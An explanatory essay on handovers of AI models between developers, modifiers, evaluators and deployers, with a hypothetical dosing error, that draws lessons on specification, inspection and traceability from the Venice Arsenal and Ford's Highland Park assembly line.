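# Staged and Inspected Handover of AI Models: Lessons from the Venice Arsenal and Ford's Assembly Lines

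## How an AI model passes from one company to the next

An artificial intelligence (AI) product often goes through several companies before anyone uses it. One company trains a general-purpose model, another adapts it to a particular trade, a third may test it, and a fourth provides it to customers or patients. A handover is the point at which the model, or access to it, passes from one company to the next. The receiving company must decide how far to rely on work that it did not do and often cannot see. Manufacturers faced this problem long before computers. The Venice Arsenal, the state shipyard of the Venetian Republic, and Ford's Highland Park plant in Michigan, which began to assemble cars on a moving line in 1913, both split production into specialised stages and checked work along the way. Whether their methods suit AI depends a good deal on what AI companies hand over.

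### From base model to working system

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Once training ends, the weights contain what the model has learned, and a company can copy them and send them to another company like any other computer file. But nobody can open a file of many billions of numbers and look up the ones that produce a particular answer, such as one about the dose of a drug. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of these models as poorly understood.

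The same experts divide the making of an AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice and are sometimes carried out by different companies. The first is collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, a developer runs this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers usually train it further before release, and the released version is the base model for everyone downstream. Few companies try to develop a leading system from scratch because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

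Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. It changes the model's weights, so the result is a new model, and the change can disrupt the developer's safeguards. Fine-tuning needs much less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model, an approach that a small firm can afford.

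Evaluation means giving the model questions or tasks and scoring what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not list it as a separate stage; developers alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the model meets its specification. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) does treat "verifying and validating" as a separate phase before deployment, in a list reproduced in *The AI Value Chain* (2025) by the Bennett Institute for Public Policy and OECD. A separate phase allows someone else to test the model, instead of leaving the company that changed it to assess its own work.

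Once a model has passed its tests, companies turn it into a product by adding a user interface, filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and connections to other software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built from several models and many other components. Deployment makes such a system available for real use. During the monitoring that follows, companies collect feedback and issue updates.

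| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Cleaned text, images and other data | A base model, as weights or as access |
| Fine-tuning | The base model, plus examples of the new task | A model with changed weights, or access to it |
| Evaluation | Access to the model, plus test questions | Scores and a report, but no model |
| Integration and deployment | The fine-tuned model and, with luck, the test report | A working system |
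| Use and monitoring | The system's answers | Complaints, error reports and usage data, if anyone collects them |

The developer is the company that trains the base model, a modifier is a company that alters a model it did not train, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system. However, in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the firm that adapts the model the "deployer" and the bank or clinic that runs it the "user". They warn that the European Union's AI Act uses yet another set of terms.

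### Handing over weights and giving access

A developer can hand over a model by supplying its weights, or it can keep the weights on its own computers and take customers' requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and reuse without restriction. Whether it holds the weights matters most to the receiving company.

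*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model works on), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. With these, the receiver can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next unit of text, not only the final answer. It can repeat a test as often as it likes on an unchanged copy. It can also fine-tune the model however it wants, including in ways that remove the safeguards.

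A company that receives only a model's weights cannot tell from them what data the developer used or left out. To rebuild the model with a different data mixture or architecture, it needs training materials and recipes that the developer may never have released. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build fully open search agents, calls this a "dead end" for organisations that depend on fine-tuning other people's releases, if those releases stop. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take the model back and, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), has no central point from which to monitor how they use or alter it.

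A customer that uses a model through an API sends text in and gets text out, but can't see what happens in between. The supplier may process the request, run one or more models, and process the answer. The customer can test this hidden procedure with as many questions as it is willing to pay for, but a passing score applies only to the whole procedure as it was on the day of the test, because the supplier can change it afterwards. The same control lets the supplier repair a fault for every customer at once, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

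A customer cannot always be sure which model it is testing. Many people reach models through relays, middlemen who forward requests to a model and send back its replies. A relay can advertise one model and serve another, for some requests or all of them, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) cites measurements that found such deceptive claims at a meaningful scale. The paper proposes a statistical test in which an auditor compares a relay's responses with the pattern typical of the advertised model and, if the two do not fit, looks for the candidate model whose pattern fits best.

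A modifier can also fine-tune a model whose weights it never holds. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this as joint production, in which the upstream company supplies the base model and the computing, and the downstream company supplies data and knowledge of its field. One example is an AI legal assistant that helps attorneys draft documents. It is not obvious which company "made" the resulting model, but it is clearer which one controls it. An entry dated 7 May 2026 in OpenAI's schedule of retirements restricts self-serve fine-tuning. According to an email quoted in a customer's post on the company's forum, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. By contrast, Microsoft, which sells access to some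 of the same models, had in February extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models for current customers, as davevoutila (2026) reported on its Foundry blog in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. A modifier's ability to correct its own product can therefore depend on which supplier it signed with.

Limited access also makes it harder to explain a result. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a downstream company that must give a reason for each of its system's predictions. The company cannot probe the upstream model as it would its own, so it has to combine its suppliers' explanations, which become less trustworthy as more of them are combined.

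### How common the dependence is

The largest attempt to chart these ties is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers started with 36 makers of large models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Alibaba. For each one, they searched Google for partnerships, deals, investments and similar ties, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read each page twice and extracted every relationship it found between two parties, with its type, direction and status. The researchers checked 50 of these relationships by hand. Forty-five were right in every field and one had the wrong status. They could not check the other four, for instance because the page was gone.

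The result covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped those that appear fewer than three times. They count 37,472 ties between these 4,520. Each tie is one type of relationship between two organisations in one calendar month, so the same relationship can be counted many times. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, so their investment relationship alone contributes 48 ties.

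The data most relevant to model handovers are the established ties between companies that concern models, their training or their adaptation. These ties involve 1,204 companies, and the best-connected tenth hold 84.6 per cent of the ties. Some of that concentration must come from the method, since a search that starts from 36 model makers will find a great deal about those 36. But the overall pattern of a few suppliers and many dependent companies is consistent with the high cost of pre-training.

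Individual entries show how long a chain can get. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, licensed OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, so the chain included three companies before any customer. IBM rents OpenAI models when its clients' applications need a larger one. The map shows which companies supply which others, and it does not always follow a single model. In the tree that Cen and colleagues draw downward from OpenAI, a car brand's dashboard assistant appears below ByteDance, but it runs on ByteDance's own model. A fault in an OpenAI model would therefore not necessarily spread down the tree.

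The study also cannot show what share of AI products are built on another company's model. It counts only publicly reported ties, mostly from sources in English, and about 80 per cent of them appear in a single document. Cen (2025), in a talk on *AI Supply Chains*, said that confidentiality clauses hide many of the details, and that a company's press release and its securities filing may describe the same deal differently.

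In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, to reconstruct the models' family trees. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations, but most families are shallower. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them, about 90 per cent, descended from 161 base models, usually within one or two rounds of fine-tuning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads go to models altered at least twice. Hobbyists make many of these models, so the figures do not measure commerce, but they do show that one base model can have many descendants. Only 67 per cent of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had a model card,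 the document that describes a model's uses and limits, and the cards tended to get shorter from parent to child.

### A wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, company A trains a base model and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and fine-tunes the model to answer questions about medication, using several thousand questions and answers that pharmacists wrote for it. B hires company C to test the result, and C reports that the model answered nearly all of C's test questions correctly. D, a chain of clinics, reads the report, buys access to B's model through an API, and builds the model into an app that can look up a patient's record.

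A parent asks the app how much of a medicine to give a child. The record gives the child's weight as 26 pounds, a little under 12 kilograms. The correct dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, or about 177 milligrams. The app answers 390 milligrams, and the child receives more than twice the correct dose.

Since 390 is 15 times 26, a weight in pounds was probably treated as kilograms, but the arithmetic doesn't show where this happened. A's base model may handle units unreliably. B's pharmacists may have written every example in kilograms, so that the fine-tuned model treats any weight as kilograms. D's software may have dropped the word "pounds" when it copied the number from the record. C may have asked only about patients weighed in kilograms, in which case its report was accurate but could not have revealed the problem. Several of these can be true together, and every company might still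 be able to show that it delivered what it had promised.

Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge about a model is divided among the organisations that handle it. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically able. The organisation at the end of the chain knows its own use best but may not know about failures found earlier. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from that last organisation. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the way the parts interact and appear only in use. An interaction problem would occur, for example, if an app passed on a weight without its unit and the model treated it as kilograms.

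Manufacturers have names for most of this. They would call the overdose an escaped defect, a fault that passes every inspection and reaches the user. D used C's report as an acceptance test, the check a recipient relies on when deciding whether to take a part or a model. The parent, the clinic and perhaps a court will later want traceability, the ability to follow a finished product back to the maker and stage of each part. The Arsenal and Highland Park had to deal with the same problems in timber and steel, which an inspector could at least pick up and measure. Their practice is relevant because A, B, C and D left open what companies must specify, check and record at each handover so that somebody catches a defect before it reaches the patient, or can trace it if nobody does.

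## How the Venice Arsenal divided, checked and marked its work

Venice founded the Arsenal in about 1104, and the yard built and repaired the city's ships until Napoleon's conquest in 1797. Its best-known product was the galley, a long, shallow ship with oars and sails, which Venice used for war and the spice trade. About 1,550 men ordinarily worked there in the 1580s, according to a description from the time reprinted in *Breve guida all’Arsenale di Venezia* (Toson, 2025). Each trade had its own guild (Roger Crowley, HistoryNet, 2011). Carpenters framed the ships, caulkers planked them and sealed the seams, and others made oars, masts, pulleys or gun carriages. A galley passed between groups of specialists much as an AI model passes between companies, but the specialists all worked for the same owner.

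### Marked trees and templates

The work began in the forest. A hull needed curved ribs and forked pieces as well as straight planks, and shipwrights preferred timber that had grown into the right shape. Good crooked oak was scarce, and Wilson and Favotto (2023), in *From seedlings to ships*, trace much of it to the Montona valley in Istria, now in Croatia, which Venice reserved for the Arsenal from the fifteenth century.

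Officials marked the trees they wanted for ships so that nobody would take them for houses or firewood. They had to plan far ahead, because a straight oak needed 30 to 35 years to reach a usable size and a bent one 50 to 60. The Senate, which governed the yard, issued its first order about the Montona valley in 1538. The historian Pitteri, whom Wilson and Favotto cite, finds no evidence that anyone carried it out. In 1568, however, Niccolò Surian wrote of a "double stamping" of the valley's oaks after a census, so the practice may have started a generation after the order.

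A stamp reserved a tree but did not show which part of a ship it would make. In 1586 a reformer named Drachio complained that woodcutters often took a single bent piece from a whole oak and wasted the rest. He wanted master woodcutters to carry *sesti*, templates in the shapes the yard needed, and to look for several parts in the trunk and branches of each tree.

Drachio wanted templates to save wood, but they also served as specifications. A woodcutter in Istria could use one to choose a branch without knowing how a galley fitted together. If the branch matched, the shipwright could probably use it, and the shipwright could repeat this simple acceptance test when the timber arrived. The test covered only shape, though. Timber split along the grain is stronger than timber sawn across it, but both can match the same template.

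It is less clear how widely woodcutters used templates. In a second report, in 1596, Drachio wrote that "the wood obeys the sesto and not the sesto to the wood". Wilson and Favotto read this as a sign that the yard had adopted his advice, but the passage is in the future tense and seems to describe what would happen if it did. Their stronger evidence is from 1624, when Matteo Zorzi, reporting to the Senate on a shortage of bent oak, required a delegate to choose trees on Corfu that matched the Arsenal's templates and sizes. Drachio had gone into exile after workers threatened to kill him over his reforms.

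Foresters changed how they chose trees, and by 1657 managers of the Cansiglio forest were apparently also bending living trees so they would grow into the shapes the yard required.

Because the Arsenal had little room, woodcutters often left felled logs in the forest to season. Rafts then brought the timber down the rivers to Venice, where the yard kept it in a corner of its basin, often underwater. Carpenters built the hull in a roofed shed 46 metres long with a slope down to the water. They laid the keel, raised the frames on it, and added the planking and the deck. According to Toson, a hull took about two months.

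### Hulls in storage and hulls under tow

Many hulls then went into storage instead of to sea. A galley lasted about ten years, and Venice needed only about ten in peacetime, so one new ship a year would have maintained the fleet. War with the Ottoman Empire required many more. The Ottoman yard at Constantinople could build and repair as many as 250 ships at once. In 1545 the Senate decided that Venice needed 100 galleys and told the Arsenal to find a way to supply them.

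A hull kept under a roof on dry land lasted far longer than one in the water, so the yard could build up a reserve slowly, finish the ships when war threatened, and take them apart again afterwards. Keeping 100 galleys afloat would have required building ten a year, at great cost in money and oak. Wilson and Favotto compare the reserve system to the modern practice of making parts for stock and assembling them to order. The system seems to have worked, at least for a time. In 1602 the official in charge of the reserve, Giovanni Battista Contarini, counted 109 galleys, although he warned that stocks of raw material had fallen considerably. Roser (2020), in *Collected Blog Posts of AllAboutLean.com 2017*, estimates that the average hull waited years to be finished.

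This created a record-keeping problem, since the people who finished a ship might never have met those who began it. According to Crowley, the yard numbered each stored hull and put the same number on its mast, rigging, rowing benches, weapons and anchors, which it kept in separate warehouses. A worker could collect a complete set without measuring anything. As Crowley describes it, the number linked a mast to a hull but did not identify the carpenter who made the mast, which traceability also requires.

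When the order came, workers launched the hull and a boat towed it past the storehouses. Pero Tafur, a Spanish traveller, watched this in 1436. Workers handed out ropes, bread, weapons and mortars from the windows of buildings on both sides of the water, each from a different window. By the time the galley passed the last buildings, it had its crew and oars. Tafur counted ten fully armed galleys "between the hours of three and nine", or one about every 36 minutes. Wilson and Favotto point out that he may have seen a single day's special effort.

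The most famous demonstration came in July 1574, when Venice entertained Henri III of France. Most modern accounts rely on Lane's *Venetian ships and shipbuilders of the Renaissance* (1934), but they differ on how long workers took to complete the galley. Wilson and Favotto write that workers turned a bare hull into a complete galley in a few hours. Roser writes that the king watched during his lunch. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes the management methods associated with Toyota, says it took one hour. In all three versions, the workers started with a hull that carpenters had already built.

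### Did Venice build a ship a day?

Popular accounts often leave out that starting point. The introduction to Crowley's article credits the Arsenal with two new ships a day. The figure fits his account of 1570, when war broke out over Cyprus and Venice had 100 galleys at sea within 50 days. But those galleys came from the reserve and were new only in that crews had not yet sailed them. Toson's guide, printed in Italian and English, shows how easily the error arises. In the Italian text, the yard at its busiest launched a hull a day (*varava uno scafo al giorno*). In the English text, this becomes "producing a finished hull per day".

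Crowley's own figures for construction are much lower. In 1537–38 the Arsenal built 50 hulls in ten months, or about one every six days, a rate he calls astonishing. If each hull took two months, the yard had about ten under construction at a time. Building one a day would have required about 60 at a time and enough timber for 365 a year. The yard could plausibly outfit a galley, or even several, in a day, but there is no good evidence that it could build one that fast.

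Workers who outfitted a galley in a few hours could not examine its hull plank by plank. The speed that impressed Henri III therefore depended on trusting work that other people had finished, and presumably checked, years earlier.

### Standard parts that still needed fitting

An interchangeable part is made so exactly that any copy fits without adjustment. A standardised part follows a common design, but a worker may have to trim it to fit. Wilson and Favotto, who take the distinction from the historian David Hounshell, class the structural parts of a Venetian galley as standardised. Timber varied in size and shape, and carpenters cut it with hand tools. The master shipwrights also worked by eye, without drawn plans, so two hulls of the same design could easily differ by more than a close joint would allow.

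The equipment that workers added under tow was closer to interchangeable. An oar or a sail can be slightly too long and still do its job, and Wilson and Favotto judge that such parts would fit any hull "within the tolerances required". Crowley goes further and describes rudders, rigging and deck furniture as interchangeable by the mid-sixteenth century. Roser, more cautiously, writes that the yard cut benches and masts close to their final size and that workers made small adjustments as they installed them. The numbered tags suggest that Roser is nearer the truth, since a yard with fully interchangeable rudders would have had less reason to reserve one for a particular hull. They are not proof, because tags also help a storekeeper check that a set is complete.

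Rope had no standard length. Workers pulled as much as they needed through holes in the storehouse wall and cut it there, according to *The Venetian Corderia*, a page by the rope museum Antica Corderia Verona.

Hand fitting limited what an inspector could learn in advance. An inspector can check an interchangeable part against a gauge on a bench and know that it will fit every product of that model. At the Arsenal, an inspector could reject a rib that was rotten or badly out of shape, but could not be sure that a good one would fit until a carpenter had worked it into a particular hull. The final check had to come after fitting and required someone who could judge a joint. Each new ship needed its own fitting and check, as did any replacement rib.

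This had some benefit, because a carpenter who trims every joint handles every piece of wood and may notice a crack that a gauge would miss. But it can also hide earlier faults. If carpenters quietly correct badly cut timber, the ship is sound, but the woodcutter keeps cutting badly because nobody has complained.

### Inspectors, labels and coloured strands

The state tested its workers' skills and then inspected their work. Carpenters and caulkers started as young as ten, served apprenticeships of six to eight years, and took a practical examination before the lords of the Arsenal to become masters. Crowley writes that inspectors then checked the work every day. Caulkers had to answer for split seams, carpenters for snapped masts and rope spinners for weak lines, and they could lose their jobs for bad work. Each of these faults clearly belonged to one trade, which made it easier to decide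 whom to blame. Because inspections were daily, the inspector often knew who had done the work without needing a mark.

Rope was harder to judge because twisting hides most of the fibres, so the state controlled the work from the raw hemp onwards. *The Shipyard and Arsenal of Venice* (Thomas, 2025) describes overseers who controlled the price and quality of supplies, and officials who tested rope and labelled it by grade. Three patrician magistrates ran the rope works, known as the Tana. According to the entry *Tana* in Tassini's nineteenth-century guide to Venetian place names, nobody could make ropes above a certain thickness anywhere else. A captain who received a thick rope could therefore be fairly sure which workshop, though not which worker, had made it.

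A better-known story would fill that gap. *The Arsenal of Venice*, Roser's 2017 post on the blog AllAboutLean, reports that each rope maker added coloured strands in a personal combination, so that the yard could trace a broken rope to its maker. The strands would have worked better than a label because they run through every piece of a cut rope, while a label stays with only one. But Roser gives no source. Thomas, who draws on both Lane and Robert Davis, the other leading historian of the yard, mentions labels for quality but not coloured strands. Crowley, who recommends both historians' books, does not mention the strands either. The story may be true, but for now it should count as Roser's report and not as an established practice of the Arsenal.

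Some defects escaped all of these checks. In the 1430s two master shipwrights, Nicolò Palopano and Bernardo di Bernardo, were competing for the state's favour, and officials sent galleys by both men to the fleet for evaluation. In 1437 they dismissed Bernardo after several of his merchant galleys foundered in a storm. The losses were easy to connect with him because a master shipwright set the basic shape of each of his galleys, but it would have been harder to show that the shape was at fault. Weak timber or bad caulking can also sink a ship in a storm, and nobody could inspect the sunken galleys. Still, several losses under one designer make bad luck or a single bad plank less likely.

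### Was it an assembly line?

The Lean Enterprise Institute calls the Arsenal the first known example of "flow" production, in which the product moves through a fixed sequence of steps. Roser accepts that the yard made a great advance when it began towing hulls to the work instead of bringing all the work to one spot. But he strongly rejects the term "assembly line" because the yard had little or no machinery, nobody set the speed of production, and the workers were unruly and stole materials, tools and time.

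Wilson and Favotto think Roser is wrong. They say he objects that the yard had no mechanisation, no automation and too little volume. On the first two points, they reply that he is judging the yard by later technology. Workers can run a production line entirely by hand, as Ford's did in their first trial with magnetos in 1913. On volume, they argue that he looks at 1797, when the yard was building a few large ships, and overlooks the earlier period when it could assemble several galleys in a day. But Roser does not give low volume as a reason in his two posts on the Arsenal. His reasons there include disorder, which Wilson and Favotto do not address, and the lack of a set pace, which they answer only by pointing to other lines that workers paced by hand.

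The disagreement is limited to the final outfitting, the only stage for which Wilson and Favotto claim an assembly line. They accept that the yard's other processes ran as separate workshops. Whether or not the outfitting counts as a line, the hull passed fixed stations in a fixed order. The lack of a set pace may even have helped, because the yard fitted parts by hand and crews needed to be able to hold the boat while someone trimmed a part that did not fit.

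### One owner, and orders that failed

The Venetian state owned the yard, controlled its most important forests, set the standards and sailed the warships. Wilson and Favotto compare the Senate to a head office, with the Arsenal as its production division and the forest managers as its suppliers. If a rope broke in a storm, the state could lose its own ship, so it had good reason to check the rope. It also heard about faults from its own captains and could order changes in the forest or the workshop. Some of the workers went to sea too, and Thomas notes that caulkers regularly served aboard to make emergency repairs. The four companies behind the wrong dose of medicine have no common owner who could hear about faults and order changes at all of them.

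Even so, the Senate often failed to get what it ordered. Roser describes workers who received their wages for appearing once a day and did little else. Others used the yard's tools and wood for private jobs, or took them home. Officials tried a police force, attendance rules, extra pay and free wine (about two litres per worker per day in 1630), but they rarely enforced the rules strictly. This is hard to reconcile with Crowley's account of daily inspection and dismissal for poor work, though Crowley also writes that the workers had more or less guaranteed employment for life. Perhaps Crowley is describing the rules, and Roser is describing what happened when people ignored them.

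The forests had similar troubles. Magistrates who wanted firewood or building timber competed with those who wanted ships. Floods and livestock damaged the trees, and the local people Venice put to work there resisted its orders. In 1714 a new war with the Ottomans over the Morea, in southern Greece, led Venice to start six large sailing ships of a new design that needed more timber than earlier ones. Six months later, woodcutters had felled almost all the bent oak the ships required, but less than half of the straight oak and about a quarter of the knees, the angled pieces that brace a ship's joints. Little of this timber had reached the yard, and the Arsenal could finish only two of the six ships within the next year. The Senate responded with a survey of Istria that divided its forests into 24 districts and graded each for quality, more than 175 years after its first order about Montona's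 oaks.

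## How Ford divided assembly and placed its inspectors

The Ford Motor Company opened its Highland Park plant in January 1910 to build a single model, the Model T. At first, workers assembled each car on one spot while others brought them the parts. In April 1913, managers tried a moving line for the magneto, which makes the current for the engine's sparks. By early 1914, they had added one for the chassis, the car without its body. Each chassis passed one worker after another, much as a galley at the Arsenal passed the storehouse windows. But Ford's workers had only about a minute and a half each, which left no time to trim a part that did not fit.

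The best account of the plant is Arnold and Faurote's *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops*, first published in 1915. The Lean Enterprise Institute finds it remarkable how much Ford let them publish, including the steps in making every component and the position of every machine. Henry Ford's own books cover more years, but their figures need checking.

### Gauges and parts that fit

A gauge is a tool made to the permitted limits of one dimension. An inspector tries a part in it to see whether the part passes, and doesn't have to rely on judgment. Henry Ford's 1926 book *Today and Tomorrow* describes a machine that gauged bushings, the metal sleeves in which shafts turn. It carried them past three pairs of discs, which removed first the bushings that were too long, then those of the right length, then those that were too short. Another gauge tested all eight cams on a camshaft in ten seconds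 and flashed a light if one was too high or too low.

Gauging saves little if most parts fail, so the plant first had to make them nearly alike. According to Nye's *What Was the Assembly Line?*, Ford's managers borrowed from gun makers the practice of giving each machine a single operation, so that nobody had to keep resetting it. They also ran machines on electric motors. In older factories, a central engine drove the machines through long shafts and belts. The belts slipped, so each machine's speed varied with the load on the others, and the parts varied too. Nye credits these changes, along with dividing labour and placing machines in order of use, with nearly doubling the number of cars per worker in 1911, two years before the moving line.

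The line could not have worked without parts that fit without filing. Each chassis line turned out 300 chassis in eight hours, or one every 96 seconds. A worker who had to file a bracket would have held up everyone behind him or let the chassis go by unfinished. Unlike the Arsenal's inspectors, Ford's could settle most questions of fit at a bench before the part reached the car.

This made the gauges a possible source of error, since a worn gauge can pass every bad part. By 1926 the company worked to a thousandth of an inch on many of its parts and had hired Carl Johansson, the Swedish inventor of steel blocks that toolmakers combine to make up exact lengths. Accuracy mattered because the company now sent parts to 31 assembly plants around the United States, and parts for more than 48,000 cars were on the railways at any time. A bad gauge in Detroit could have spoiled all those parts before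 anyone tried to assemble a car.

Cars assembled from parts that pass their gauges can still behave differently. In *My Life and Work* (1922), Ford and Crowther write that the parts of a Model T need "no fitting of any kind". But they report that experienced drivers found no two cars quite the same, and could pick out a car they had driven for an hour from a group of identical-looking ones. The book does not explain why. Small differences within the permitted limits probably combined differently from car to car, which no gauge for a single part could have detected.

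### Forty-five operations

*How the Model T Was Assembled* (Weber, 2008) reprints Arnold and Faurote's list of the operations on the 327-foot chassis line. The list accounts for 73 men.

| Operations | Men | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 9 | Mudguard brackets and rear spring, on a side line that supplied two main lines |
| 3–9 | 13 | Axles, front spring, fuel tank and grease |
| 10–19 | 15 | Engine, spark plugs, dashboard and muffler |
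| 20–34 | 22 | Steering column, pedals, wiring, pans under the engine, wheels and carburettor |
| 35 | 3 | Checking and recording of chassis and car numbers |
| 36–42 | 7 | Steering connection, radiator, front-axle joint and paint on the bolts |
| 43 | 1 | Final inspection |
| 44–45 | 3 | Water in the radiator, first start and drive out of the building |

Four of the 73 men were checkers or inspectors. At operation 35, two checkers, one on each side of the chassis, recorded its numbers and also acted as inspectors. A head checker inspected their records and kept his own number book. At operation 43, one inspector looked over the chassis and tagged any defects.

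The numbers let someone look up each car later. This mattered because the Model T changed far more than its reputation suggests. Nye counts more than 100 design changes a month in 1913 alone, so two cars that looked alike could contain different parts. But Weber lists no record of who had worked on a chassis. Ford and Crowther add that the factory kept no record of its experiments and relied on foremen to remember what they had tried. Connecting a fault with a new method would therefore have depended on a foreman's memory.

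The order of the work also limited what the inspectors could find. The checkers at operation 35 could not inspect the joint that connected the steering, because a worker did not close it until operation 36. The final inspector could, but he had at most 96 seconds for the whole chassis, and possibly less. *Ford Model T Assembly Line, Highland Park Plant, 1914*, a note on a photograph from The Henry Ford museum, gives more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours on three lines by April 1914, or about 72 seconds per chassis on each line.

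The final inspector also saw the chassis before it ran. One man tightened the radiator's water connection at operation 39, but nobody filled the radiator until operation 44, so a leak would have appeared only after the chassis had left the inspector. The two men at operation 44 also helped to start the engine, so faults that showed only in a running car were left for the driver at operation 45, or people outside, to find. Two of the museum's other photographs, *Testing Ford Model T Engines on Chassis outside the Highland Park Plant* and *Model T Chassis Inspection at Highland Park Plant, 1914*, show some of this later checking. In the second, men inspect finished chassis before loading them onto railway wagons.

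Men whose main job was assembly also did some of the checking. At operation 9, a worker injected grease into the rear-axle housing. Ten operations later, another worker had to check that the grease was there before replacing the plug. This check took very little time and came at the last convenient moment.

### The piston-rod bench

The plant's best evidence of how an inspector could help comes from a much smaller job, joining each piston to the rod that connects it to the crankshaft. Under the old method, 28 men worked at two benches, and each did the whole job, pushing the pin out of the piston, oiling it, slipping the rod into place, pushing the pin through both, tightening one screw and opening another. Nobody inspected the assemblies, and workers on the engine line sent many back as defective.

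A foreman timed the work with a stopwatch and found that the men spent four hours of a nine-hour day on their feet, fetching parts and pushing away finished ones. He divided the job into three steps, put a slide on the bench with three men on each side, and placed an inspector at the end.

Ford and Crowther write that the 28 men had assembled 175 pistons and rods a day, at three minutes and five seconds each. The 175 must be each man's output, which makes 4,900 for the whole group. At that speed, one man would finish 175 in a nine-hour day. If the 28 men had made 175 between them, each would have finished about six a day, or one every 86 minutes.

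After the change, seven men made 2,600 in eight hours, or about 371 each. Each man made 2.1 times as many per day as before, and 2.4 times as many per hour because the new day was shorter. Ford and Crowther remark that there is no need to calculate the savings, but the calculation is needed here because taking the printed figure literally gives a gain of almost sixtyfold.

Even the twofold gain in output per man is impressive, since the seven men must be six assemblers and an inspector who did no assembly. Most of the gain probably came from cutting out the walking. A man who recovers four hours out of nine can do 1.8 times as much work without moving his hands any faster.

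The same book has a similar slip about the magneto. It says that one man made 35 to 40 in nine hours, "or about twenty minutes" each, but that output allows only 14 or 15 minutes. The difference affects the usual story about the division of labour, because splitting the job into 29 operations cut the time to 13 minutes and 10 seconds, which is a large saving from 20 minutes but a small one from 14. The bigger savings came later, when managers raised the line by eight inches and adjusted its speed, which cut the time to five minutes.

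According to an account from the time, reproduced by the Model T Ford Club of America (MTFCA), the inspector gauged every piston assembly, and the engine line then rejected none. The inspector had about 11 seconds for each assembly. Previously, returns had delayed the engine line, and workers had to take the faulty assemblies apart and rebuild them.

The foreman had changed two things at once, so the result does not show whether the assemblers made fewer mistakes. They may have made as many as before, with the inspector now catching them. We would need a count of his rejections to know, and neither account gives one. Still, faulty assemblies stopped reaching the next department, which had previously had to deal with them.

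Ford's parts were not identical. Any piston would fit any engine, but pistons varied in weight, so workers weighed each one and punched one to four marks in its head to show its weight class. Pistons in the same class differed by no more than three-quarters of an ounce. The inspector then sorted the finished assemblies, presumably so that the four pistons in an engine would balance.

### The man who puts in the bolt

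Dividing a job makes it quicker to learn and easier to time, but it can also split the work on a single joint among several people. "The man who puts in a bolt does not put on the nut," Ford and Crowther write, and a third man tightens it. Nobody is responsible for the whole joint. If it comes apart on the road, the first man can say that he put in the bolt and the second that he put on the nut, while the third may have tightened it properly on a damaged thread.

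Nye takes the opposite view. He writes that the line made responsibility for installing each part clear, and that anyone who slacked soon caused a visible hold-up. Weber's list partly supports both views. One man placed and fixed the spark plugs, so a loose plug could be traced to him. One man also did the whole steering joint at operation 36, including its bolts, nuts and pins, so Ford's remark about the bolt was not true of every joint. But one worker put the muffler in place at operation 19, and another tightened and pinned its nuts at operation 28. For the pans under the engine, two men placed the bolts and nuts and four others tightened them.

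Nye's point about hold-ups applies best to slow work, because a man who falls behind delays the next one and everybody notices. If he keeps up by leaving a nut half tight, he delays nobody. The next worker might still catch the fault if his own task depended on it. For example, a worker who has to put a pin through the nut can't do so if it is missing, but he can easily do so if it is only loose.

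Even so, Ford, like the Arsenal, had the advantage of a single owner. A foreman who found loose engine pans could walk over to the six men who fastened them, watch them work and change the job the same afternoon.

### The speed of the line

The time a man had for a job limited how carefully he could do it. Ford and Crowther say that the company set line speeds by experiment. On the magneto line, 60 inches a minute was too fast and 18 too slow, so managers settled on 44. They write that a man must have "every second necessary but not a single unnecessary second" and that nobody should hurry him.

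Some of the people who ran the plant remembered it differently. In the 1950s, researchers interviewed more than 200 former Ford employees for a history of the company. One was William Klann, who joined as a machinist in 1905 and became a superintendent at Highland Park. "Ford was one of the worse shops for driving the men," he said. According to the interviews, supervisors didn't need to tell anyone to work faster because they could speed up the conveyor.

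Klann was speaking decades later, but he had little reason to invent a charge against himself. The interviews probably understate the pressure, because they come mostly from managers and foremen. Most of the men on the line were recent immigrants with little training and few prospects of promotion. Some foremen showed consideration, for instance by taking a man's place while he went to the toilet. But turnover had become alarmingly high by 1913, and Nye counts it as an important motive for the wage of five dollars a day that Ford introduced the next year.

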